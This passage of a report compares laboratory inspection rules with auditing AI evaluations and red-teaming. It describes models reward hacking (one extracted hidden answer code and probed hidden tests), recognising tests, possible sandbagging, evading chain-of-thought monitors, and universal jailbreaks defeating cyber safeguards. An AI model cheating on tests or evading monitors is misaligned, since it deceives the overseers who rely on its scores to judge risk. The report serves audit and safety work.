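The inspector then works in the other direction, following each of the 50 rats from the delivery record to either a final weighing or a post-mortem examination. Rat 17 has a death record from week 60 and a body weight from week 70. A technician may have confused two animals, or someone may have replaced the dead rat or invented the weight. The average in the report could be arithmetically correct in all three cases.

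If everything agrees, the inspector has good evidence that the laboratory did the study and reported it as recorded, but weaker evidence that the records are true, since a careful forger could invent a consistent set. FDA inspectors can partly make up for this by visiting during a study. They are instructed to obtain the schedule of current work and time the inspection so that they can watch that work.

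A study can have accurate records and still be unsuitable for its purpose. When the EPA reviewed IBT's work, it first checked whether the raw data supported the final report, a step it called validation review. It then checked whether the study met the guidelines for tests of that kind, but only if the study had passed the first review or was at least reliable enough to supplement other data.

### A well-recorded test can be the wrong test

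This difference was central to a dispute over bisphenol A, a chemical that can act like the hormone oestrogen. The FDA and its European counterpart judged the chemical safe at current exposures, based mainly on a few industry-funded studies that followed Good Laboratory Practice. They gave much less weight to hundreds of academic studies, many of which reported harm at low doses. Myers and colleagues objected that the rules govern record keeping and don't cover whether a study is well designed or its method sensitive enough.

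Their best evidence came from positive controls, which are substances already known to cause the effect being studied. Researchers give them to some animals to check that the test can detect the effect. In two of the industry studies, the positive control was a potent oestrogenic drug that had no reported effect, so those experiments could not have detected a weaker substance either. A third study used a strain of rat that responded to another such drug only at more than 100 times the dose in a contraceptive pill. An inspector could trace every figure in these studies to its source without finding these flaws.

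Tyl (2009), who had directed some of the criticized studies, replied in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* that the critics had ignored the different roles of exploratory research and studies that follow official test guidelines. She has a fair point, because regulators need methods whose results have an established meaning for health, and the results of a new, sensitive measurement may not have one yet. But a standard method still has to work in the laboratory that uses it, and Myers and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument about the failed controls.

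In a later reply, *Good Laboratory Practices*, Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009) said they accepted the rules' original aim of making fraud less likely through better record keeping, but objected to regulators treating compliance as a sign of good science.

The dispute over bisphenol A has continued, with the roles partly reversed. *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A*, an analysis by a food safety commission of the German Research Foundation, reports that regulators have proposed five safe limits for the chemical since 2006, the highest 250,000 times the lowest. The 2023 European limit was based on a change in the immune cells of mice. The commission objected that nobody knew what this change meant for human health, and it also raised objections about the study's raw data.

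The same check would be useful in AI evaluation. Before concluding that a model cannot carry out a cyberattack, a developer could run the test on a model known to be capable of one. If that model also failed, the test would probably be faulty.

### Failures under the current rules

Laboratories still break the rules on records. The FDA's list of its most common findings for the 2024 fiscal year includes inadequate checks by quality assurance units, departures from procedure that the study director had not authorised, and records that were not archived.

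One recent warning letter concerned Jiangsu Kerbio, a testing company. According to the newsletter of The FDA Group, a consultancy, 30 studies had no record of the final-report checks required of the quality assurance unit. Another study was still a draft but already contained a signed statement listing completed checks and their dates. When the FDA asked for evidence, the company could produce a record of only one check, of the protocol, and its date didn't match the statement.

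The case exposes a weakness in the design of the rules. Inspectors have a right to see when the unit checked a study and who did it, but the laboratory can normally withhold the findings. This presumably encourages staff to record problems frankly, but it also makes the regulator rely partly on signatures, which at Jiangsu Kerbio were often not supported by any real check.

According to MedTech Dive, two laboratories that test medical devices, SDWH and Mid-Link, had copied or falsified data. The FDA had already sent SDWH a warning letter and found its response inadequate. It then refused to accept data from either laboratory in applications until they dealt with its concerns, and said the findings cast doubt on applications that had used SDWH's data.

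Copied data is hard to detect by checking a single study's report against its raw data. If a technician copies real readings from one study into the raw data of another, the second study's report will still match its raw data exactly. An inspector has to compare studies with each other and look for series of numbers too similar to be a coincidence.

Inspections can also come too late. ENSSER, a network of scientists critical of industry testing, wrote to the European Food Safety Authority about LPT, a laboratory certified under these rules where serious breaches had gone undetected. It argued that the root problem is that companies pay for tests of their own products. Better records do not remove the incentive this creates, but they make it harder to act on without leaving evidence.

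### The counterparts in AI evaluation

Most of the rules are easy to adapt to the steps between an AI test task and a release decision. The table marks an AI counterpart as a proposal if it follows from the laboratory rule but is not established practice among AI developers.

| Laboratory rule | Counterpart for an AI evaluation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol approved before the study | A dated plan that fixes the tasks, harness settings, number of runs and reasons for excluding a run | Proposal |
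| Named study director | One person who answers for the evaluation and signs the report | Proposal |
| Identity of each batch, with a reserve sample | A digital fingerprint of the exact model tested, and a stored copy | Proposal; developers do name the model in their reports |
| Raw data recorded at once | A transcript that the software saves as the run proceeds | Practice, but with no common rule on completeness |
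| Corrections that leave the original readable | Storage that keeps every earlier score and the reason for changing it | Proposal |
| Separate quality assurance unit | Staff outside the evaluation team who check the report against the transcripts | Proposal |
| Master schedule of all studies | A list of every evaluation started, including abandoned ones | Proposal |
| Archive with a keeper and an index | A searchable store with restricted access and a fixed retention period | Proposal |
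| Inspection and study audit | An outside auditor who traces reported figures to transcripts and back | Proposal as a general duty; some developers grant limited access |

Some of these practices would be easier for an AI developer than for a laboratory. Software can date and sign every record without relying on a technician's diligence. The master schedule would be harder to copy. A two-year rat study is difficult to leave off the schedule because it occupies a room and a staff, but an engineer can run a dangerous-capability test in an afternoon and decide whether to call it an official evaluation only after seeing the result.

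The FDA's rules exempt basic exploratory studies of whether a substance might be useful. An AI developer with a similar exemption could run a test informally, adjust the settings until the score looked acceptable, and write the protocol afterwards. To prevent this, the developer's list of tests would have to include informal runs of any test that the developer later uses to support a decision.

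## How one evaluation result changed with the treatment of cheating

People can calculate different results from the same AI test records when they disagree about which runs succeeded. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated three results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from one set of runs. They ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270.

### The 50 per cent time horizon

These hours measure the difficulty of the tasks a model can do. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time humans typically need for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person does.

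The method is described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For the remaining tasks it relies mainly on estimates. It runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts success from the human time. One way to write such a curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

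Here t is the human time for a task, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half. If h is 11.3 hours and b is 1, the model should complete about 92 per cent of one-hour tasks and 18 per cent of 50-hour tasks.

To estimate the time horizon accurately, METR needs long tasks that the model fails. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and that METR had measured human times for just five of those. If a model appears to pass most of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50 per cent beyond them, where there are no tasks to check it against. METR says any estimate above 16 hours is unreliable with these tasks.

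### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same type of harness.

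METR's standard rule counts cheating runs as failures, which gives Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 40 hours. If METR discards those runs, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper bound is equivalent to more than five years of full-time work. If METR counts the runs as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours.

Each rule depends on an assumption about what would have happened without the cheating. Marking the runs as failures understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes treats finding the answer as equivalent to working it out. Discarding them assumes that the remaining runs are a fair sample, and it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

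The failure rule is the easiest to defend for reporting a score, because it was METR's rule before anyone saw Sol's results. It is less suitable for deciding whether a model is too weak to be dangerous, because if it is wrong, it probably understates what the model can do.

METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly resampling its tasks and runs, so they show how much a result might vary with different tasks or attempts under one rule for handling cheating. They do not include the uncertainty about which rule to use. A reader who saw only "5 to 40 hours" would not know that another treatment of the same runs gives 270 hours.

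METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the highest danger level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but this evidence is weaker than a robust measurement would have been, because a trend does not reliably show whether a particular model has departed from it, and the other scores came from the company under evaluation.

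### How METR looks for cheating

OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's final version and to a "railfree" version, which apparently lacked some safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought. It received updated answers to a questionnaire about risk and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication.

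METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs that may involve cheating, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the score. METR described this process more fully in its November 2025 evaluation of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An automated monitor checked 385 runs and flagged 27, and reviewers confirmed 14 as cheating. Marking those 14 as failures cut the model's time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

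The review depends on the monitor flagging the right runs. In METR's test, the monitor caught 95 per cent of known cases of cheating by other models, but a new model may cheat in ways that those cases do not include. An auditor could read a random sample of the 358 runs that the monitor did not flag. If she read 60 and found no cheating, up to about 15 cheating runs could still plausibly remain among the rest, slightly more than the number METR confirmed.

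A second detection method also helps. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) compares two ways of detecting this kind of cheating, also called reward hacking, on the same set of runs. One used a model to read the outputs, and the other searched for unusually high scores. Both found the same two cases, the model found two more, and the score search found one more. Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate animal populations. Multiplying the two totals, four and three, and dividing by the two shared cases gives an estimate of six cases. Five were found, so both methods may have missed one. The estimate is very rough with so few cases, and it assumes that the methods tend to miss different things.

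The treatment of cheating now affects the result much more than it used to. Counting cheating runs as successes raises the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by almost 40 per cent. It roughly doubles the horizon of GPT-5.4, from about 6 hours to 13, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). For Sol, it multiplies the horizon by more than 20.

### Recomputing a score

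In an invented example, a model makes ten attempts at tasks of different lengths, and the scorer passes seven. A reviewer then finds that three of those passes came from cheating.

| Run | Human time | Scorer's result | Reviewer's finding | Cheating as failure | Cheating discarded | Cheating as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | Pass | Honest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 30 minutes | Pass | Honest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
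| 3 | 1 hour | Pass | Honest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 hours | Fail | Honest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 hours | Pass | Honest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 hours | Fail | Honest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 8 hours | Pass | Cheated | 0 | – | 1 |
| 8 | 8 hours | Fail | Honest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 16 hours | Pass | Cheated | 0 | – | 1 |
| 10 | 16 hours | Pass | Cheated | 0 | – | 1 |
| Success rate | | | | 4 of 10 (40%) | 4 of 7 (57%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |

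If the developer's policy called for stronger safeguards at 50 per cent, the choice of rule would determine whether they were required. The gap is wider on the 16-hour tasks, where the model scores 0 out of 2, has no score, or scores 2 out of 2, depending on the rule. If a second reviewer judged run 7 to be honest, the rate under the failure rule would also rise to 50 per cent and meet the threshold.

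An auditor can check the arithmetic in this table with a pencil. To recompute a real score, and to know what it refers to, she needs more records:

- The version of every task. When METR moved to its current set in January 2026, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model was the same.
- The exact version of the model. While METR was testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it learned that a bug might have affected the version it had been told was final the day before, and that it should ideally repeat its tests.
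- The harness settings, including the instructions, tools and computing budget. In a one-week project published by BlueDot Impact, a participant found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 10 out of 10 runs of one task. After the participant added a line threatening disqualification, it cheated in 3 out of 10.
- A list of every attempt, including abandoned ones. METR often has to restart runs because its software breaks or a task needs fixing.
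- The exclusions and the reasons for them. METR found seven faulty tasks in the evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and leaving them out raised the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.
- The code that scores the runs and calculates the result. In March 2026 METR corrected a mathematical mistake that had affected its published horizons.
- The transcripts, with the reviewers' decisions on each suspected case.

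METR publishes its analysis code and the raw data behind its chart of time horizons, so outsiders can repeat those calculations. By early September 2026 it had not added Sol to the chart. To check the decisions about cheating, an auditor also needs the transcripts, which are harder to publish because they can reveal the answers to future models. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 transcripts for studying cheating and deliberate underperformance, but METR released only the 7,179 from tasks that were already public. An auditor bound by confidentiality could read the rest.

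CAISI, a US government centre for AI standards, gives two examples of what transcripts can show. Programmers discovered that models could find answers in the stored history of some coding tasks, then used published transcripts to work out which scores this had affected. CAISI also learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they had run a test without internet access, while CAISI had run the same test with it. The test's documentation had not clearly specified whether models should have access.

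METR's results suggest how large a difference an auditor should accept when repeating runs. METR ran the same tasks in two versions of its testing software and got 122 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one and 164 in the other, which are well within each other's margin of error. An auditor who got 164 minutes in a repeat would have little reason to accuse anyone of misreporting 122.

### Faults in the test itself

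OpenAI found many faulty tasks in two widely used programming benchmarks. In both, a model changes code to solve problems from real software projects, and hidden tests check whether the changes work.

OpenAI helped to create the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three software experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an older test, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of the 500, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The review found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138.

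Most of these faults made the hidden tests too strict. One problem was to improve a program that draws diagrams of code. Its tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the instructions, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI reviewed. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the full set of 500, and OpenAI did not give the other 362 the same review. Because OpenAI picked problems that a model often failed, it was likely to find tests that reject good answers and unlikely to find tests that accept bad ones. It also found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. This means the models had seen them in training, which is a different reason to distrust successes.

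OpenAI then recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes its review of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286. AI agents built on OpenAI's Codex investigated these before a researcher made the final judgement that 200 of the 731 (27.4 per cent) were broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their review identified 249 (34.1 per cent) as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken overall. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

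OpenAI organised both audits and had its own models' scores at stake. Its use of outside engineers is some protection against bias, as is the fact that it was criticising tests it had promoted. An independent audit of SWE-bench Pro also found faults. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers the whole set and classes 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks as unsolvable. "Unsolvable" is a narrower category than OpenAI's "broken", which includes tests that are too easy to pass.

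The best models had reached 80.3 per cent on SWE-bench Pro. If about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, these models must have passed some of the broken ones, and an auditor should ask how. Some tests accepted incomplete work, and a model might have guessed what a strict test required or found the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. An auditor should therefore sample tasks that models pass as well as those they fail.

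METR's November 2026 update on its evaluations, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), described the abilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure". The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. A model cannot pass a task like this by finding an answer file, but the auditor has to check whether different experts would give the same work the same marks.

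### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises, or appears to recognise, that someone is testing it. The model may then behave differently than in ordinary use. It might follow rules more carefully, or it might sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of a dangerous ability.

Apollo, a group that tests models for deception, looked for sandbagging in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI, Apollo led the model to understand that a high score might cause the developer to block its release or remove some of its abilities. The model still answered almost every question correctly. In 52 per cent of these samples, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison condition. The correct answers are some evidence against sandbagging, but they can't show what the model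 would do if it didn't suspect a test.

Evaluation awareness appears to be increasing. OpenAI reported in its November 2026 system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found the newer model better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

This makes a low rate of cheating harder to interpret. The testing company Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in only 0.8 per cent of cases across 25 scenarios, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8 per cent, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. OpenAI may have trained its model to cheat less, or the model may have learned to behave well when it recognises a test, and the score alone is consistent with either explanation. METR raised this problem in its report on Sol. It found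 Sol's open cheating partly reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour. It would worry more about a later model that showed far less of it, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

Better records cannot solve this problem, because even a complete transcript shows only what the model did during the test. The auditor wants to know what the model would do when it believes that its actions are real. Inspectors of animal studies do not face this difficulty, since a rat's tumours do not depend on whether the rat recognises the laboratory. The chain of thought can help when a model writes that it suspects a test, but the absence of such a remark is weak evidence that it suspected nothing. METR found no sandbagging in 81 transcripts of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with visible reasoning, but added that it might not have found direct evidence even if sandbagging had occurred.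 Its monitor had caught 79 per cent of artificial examples.

An auditor can narrow the gap by comparing test results with the developer's records of the model's ordinary work inside the company. METR credited OpenAI for monitoring this internal work and sharing incidents. It also wrote that outsiders need deep access to internal systems to determine whether models are merely getting better at evading the monitors.

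### OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators

In May 2026 OpenAI published recommendations on how outside evaluators should test advanced models and report the results. It said evaluators should first state what claim a test supports. It also said that testing the most a model can do requires the strongest realistic harness, comparing models requires equal conditions, and testing safeguards requires a credible attacker.

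For models that carry out long tasks with tools, OpenAI wants future standards to require reports to describe the tasks and the tested system, including the model, its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards. The reports would also state the budget, such as the number of attempts, the time and the cost, and explain how the evaluator tried to bring out the model's full ability. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which a tenfold increase in the budget improved performance in simulated cyberattacks by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the highest budget.

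OpenAI asks evaluators to report how they checked for cheating, refusals, faulty tasks, answers seen in training, evaluation awareness and sandbagging, and how confirmed cases affected the score. METR's three figures for Sol are a good example of reporting the effect on the score. OpenAI does not say which of the three rules an evaluator should use.

The list covers much of what a reader needs to understand a score, but it omits things an auditor needs to recompute one: the scorer's code, a complete list of runs including abandoned ones, and stored transcripts that a second party could inspect. Every item is "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", and OpenAI does not specify who decides whether a concern is valid. OpenAI says it provides reasoning traces where evaluators need them to assess deception, sandbagging or evaluation awareness, but it sets no procedure for an evaluator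 who disagrees about whether they are needed.

OpenAI also asks evaluators of its models to include at least one baseline run with Codex, so that they do not test the model only through a stripped-down interface. This is a sensible minimum for tests of ability, but a run with Codex may fall well short of the model's best performance. In METR's preliminary comparison for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the time horizon was below an hour with Codex and about 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own harness.

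## Whether red-teaming covered the version that was released

Developers also test the safeguards meant to stop people from misusing a model. In red-teaming, people or programs try to defeat those safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help it should refuse, and a universal jailbreak works on many requests without being redesigned for each one. When red-teamers find a jailbreak, the developer changes the safeguards, so the public often gets a different version from the one the red-teamers attacked.

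### The test of GPT-5.5

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model's hacking ability and the safeguards meant to control it. OpenAI reports in the system card that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The attack had 32 steps and would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. The simulation left out many defences that real networks have, but AISI judged that the model might be able to attack small, weakly protected networks on its own once it had access to them. In its own summary, AISI calls GPT-5.5 one of the strongest models it has tested on cyber tasks.

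To control this ability, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, used other models to check conversations and block dangerous answers, and could restrict or ban accounts. AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. It got the model to help with every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model used tools.

OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI could not verify that the final configuration worked, because of what OpenAI describes only as "a configuration issue in the version provided". OpenAI had also hired outside experts for its own red-teaming campaigns, and says the final configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from those campaigns.

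These accounts are compatible, because OpenAI may have fixed the problem even though AISI had no chance to confirm it. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim argued that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards were good enough. He accepted that they might be and that account monitoring gave some further protection.

Hashim's criticism seems right. OpenAI also does not say, in its account of AISI's test, whether anyone tried AISI's jailbreak again on the final configuration, and its statement about that configuration covers jailbreaks from its own campaigns. An auditor with access to the records could look for such a retest and ask for one if it was missing.

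### From scope to release decision

The scope of a red-teaming campaign lists the harms, products and safeguards that the testers will cover. An auditor can compare it with the developer's safety policy and the list of products that will use the model. If the testers attacked only the chat product, their results may not hold for customers who connect their own software to the model.

The developer then chooses testers and gives them time and access. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that four private organisations tested the safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June. The dates don't show how much work they did, since a month could include 20 hours of testing or 2,000. Timesheets and login records would show the hours, and contracts would show which skills the developer asked for.

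Testers should record every attempt, including the failures. The auditor can compare the testers' notes with the server's list of requests from their accounts. If the server holds 900 conversations and the testers' file holds 600, someone has to explain the other 300.

Next, someone rates how serious each finding is. OpenAI first checked whether an attack on GPT-5.6 worked on several examples, then tried it on longer hacking tasks. An auditor can rate a sample of findings before seeing the original ratings, then compare the two. She should also find out who may downgrade a finding. That person should not be responsible for meeting the launch date, and should record a reason for the downgrade and tell the tester.

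Each serious finding should have a record of the change meant to fix it. The auditor has to judge whether the change deals with the weakness or only blocks the exact words the testers used.

Retesting, preferably by the original tester using variations of the attack, shows whether a fix worked. In OpenAI's automated red-teaming of GPT-5.6 with blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0 per cent of a set of hacking tasks under the best universal jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0 per cent of the time at first and 0 per cent after further changes, though the 0 per cent applies only to that attack. The run without blocking was a positive control, because it showed that the attack could work and that the safeguards stopped it.

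Finally, managers decide whether to release the model. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group found GPT-5.5's safeguards sufficient after receiving an internal version of the safeguards report. An auditor would check whether that version stated that AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration, and whether the group received it before the release decision.

Findings can be lost between red-teaming and the developer's announcement. In an invented example, a developer releases build 9 of its safeguards and announces that it blocks every verified high-severity jailbreak from its red-teaming. The testers had originally rated four findings as high-severity.

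| Finding | Final rating | Did the developer reproduce it? | Last retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | Yes | Blocked on build 9 |
| B | High | Yes | Blocked on build 8 |
| C | Medium | Yes | None |
| D | High | No | None |

The records support the announcement only for A. The developer must retest B on build 9 or show that nothing relevant changed after build 8. C no longer counts because someone lowered its rating, and D doesn't count as verified because the developer could not reproduce it. Both decisions may have been correct, but the auditor would ask why C's rating changed and invite the tester to demonstrate D.

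In its statement about GPT-5.5, OpenAI uses the same two qualifiers, "verified" and "high-severity", without giving the number of findings that each one excluded. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI left out anything serious, though the missing numbers aren't evidence that it did.

### Matching the tested and released versions

AISI received what OpenAI calls a "representative launch checkpoint" of GPT-5.5. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model, and a representative one may be identical to the released model or only close to it. An auditor can check whether the two are identical by comparing their digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from each file that change if any part of the file changes.

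The auditor also needs fingerprints of the monitoring models, the policy text they apply, and the settings that connect them to each product. In 2025 AISI found faulty settings in OpenAI's products that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation, as OpenAI reported that September. Checking that the tested and released models are identical would not reveal a fault like that.

Fingerprints of stored files also can't prove that the running service uses those files. The auditor can test this by sending the same requests to the testers' version and the public one, including some that the safeguards should block. Because a model's answers vary, she has to repeat each request several times before treating a difference as real. A check like this at the start of AISI's final round might have exposed the configuration issue in time to correct it.

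Product names don't reliably identify versions. In August 2026 OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, while users of Codex and ChatGPT Work stayed on the July versions. The names were unchanged, so OpenAI distinguished the versions by month of release. A report that "GPT-5.6 Sol" passed a test that summer could refer to either version.

Reports can also name the wrong model. In the GPT-5.5 system card, the section on AI self-improvement concludes that GPT-5.4 Thinking, an earlier model, did not reach OpenAI's High threshold. The mistake is small, but it is in the sentence that rules out a dangerous level of ability. OpenAI probably copied the sentence from an older card, since the results below it include GPT-5.5's scores.

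Some differences between the tested and released versions are harmless, and a developer can't repeat a month of red-teaming each time it corrects a spelling mistake in a menu. It can instead list every change made after the last test, explain why each one does or does not affect the safeguards, and retest those that do.

### When testers could check the fixes

Government testers had more opportunity to check OpenAI's repairs in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how AISI attacked the company's safeguards against biological misuse from May until the release of GPT-5 in August. AISI looked for weaknesses in prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI tested again, with the teams meeting about once a week. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to changes in the products, policy enforcement and the training of the monitors.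 OpenAI reports that AISI judged the safeguards to have become substantially stronger.

CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites for its user. Combined with another kind of attack, they could let an outsider control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on other sites. The full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day but does not mention a retest by CAISI, so the evidence for this repair is weaker than for the work with AISI.

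Both governments acknowledged the collaboration. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the companies gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), published by NIST, which houses CAISI, credits CAISI's research with concrete security improvements. Both refer readers to the companies' posts for details, so most public information about individual faults and fixes still comes from OpenAI.

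The 2025 work with AISI was not tied to a single launch, which left room for another round of testing if something went wrong. With GPT-5.5, a single configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final safeguards. A developer could prevent this by reserving time for a retest in the launch plan and by treating "could not verify" as an open finding that someone has to resolve or formally accept.

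For GPT-5.6, AISI and OpenAI returned to testing in several rounds. OpenAI reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the ones AISI had reported by launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. A developer can therefore fix every reported jailbreak and still have good reason to expect its safeguards to fail again.

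Developers can at least repeat earlier attacks on later models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes regression tests, which check that jailbreaks from earlier testing periods no longer work. These tests cannot show how well a model would resist a new attack. OpenAI also says that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures count only the model's own refusals, so other safeguards might catch some of the remaining 8.5 per cent.

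### When a campaign finds nothing

If AISI had stopped testing GPT-5.5 after five hours, it would have had no finished universal jailbreak to report, even though the safeguards would have been just as weak.

Suppose a red team would find a universal jailbreak once every 20 hours on average, with discoveries coming at random but at a steady rate. The chance of finding none in *T* hours is then e^(−*T*/20), which is 74 per cent for 6 hours, 37 per cent for 20 hours and 5 per cent for 60 hours. Finding no universal jailbreak is therefore very weak evidence after 6 hours and much stronger evidence after 60, so readers need to know the hours to interpret the result. Even 60 hours would be weak evidence about a more skilled attacker, who might need only two hours.

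The testers' access also affects what their results show. In the 2025 tests, AISI's team could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models and worked with account bans switched off. If a team fails even with this help, that is stronger evidence that the safeguards are sound than a failure from an ordinary account. If it succeeds, though, the hours it took understate how long an outsider would need. OpenAI says that by the end of the 2025 work, developing a universal attack set off so many warnings that an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finishing.

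VentureBeat reports that the research group FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT Agent and found three partial vulnerabilities. The group still criticised the product for relying heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, because an attacker who got past that monitoring might face few other safeguards.

### Planting faults to measure what testers miss

An auditor can measure a red team's detection rate by planting faults and counting how many the team finds. She and a few of the developer's engineers make an isolated copy of the safeguards and weaken it in 20 places. They might switch off a monitor for one kind of request, or restore a fault that the developer had already repaired. The red team doesn't know where the faults are or how many there are.

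If the team finds 12 of the 20 planted faults, this suggests that it misses about 40 per cent of similar faults. With only 20 planted faults, the true share missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 64 per cent.

Suppose the team also finds 9 real faults during the same campaign. If it finds real faults at the same 60 per cent rate, there were about 9 / 0.6 = 15, and about 6 remain unfound.

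This calculation assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. They may well be harder, because engineers plant the kinds of fault they already know about, and experienced red-teamers know about them too. If the team finds only 20 per cent of real faults, the 9 it found imply a total of 45, with 36 still undiscovered. The team would have found 12 of the 20 planted faults in either case.

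It helps to plant faults of different difficulty and report the results for each level separately. If the team finds 12 of 20 planted faults, it might have found all 8 easy ones, 3 of 6 moderate ones and 1 of 6 hard ones. The overall rate of 60 per cent would hide that the team missed nearly all the hard faults, which are the ones most likely to be known only to a skilled attacker.

The team may also search harder than usual if it knows someone is measuring it, or it may recognise a restored fault from an earlier campaign. The auditor has to count weaknesses rather than jailbreaks, since one weakness can allow hundreds of slightly different attacks. When the exercise ends, she should compare file fingerprints to check that none of the weakened files has reached the released version.

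AISI used a similar approach to compare ten ways of detecting models that deliberately underperform. It ran an auditing game, in which one team tries to uncover what another has hidden, and published the results in December 2025.

OpenAI also published results from testing GPT-5.6's monitoring system on difficult cases that experts had checked, some adapted from real use and others synthetic. The system caught 94.8 per cent of the biology cases and 80.6 per cent of the cyber cases. Because OpenAI chose hard cases, the system may catch a larger share in ordinary use. These figures measure only the monitors. A similar test of the red team would show how many of the monitors' weaknesses it could find.

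## Checking a training rule against training records

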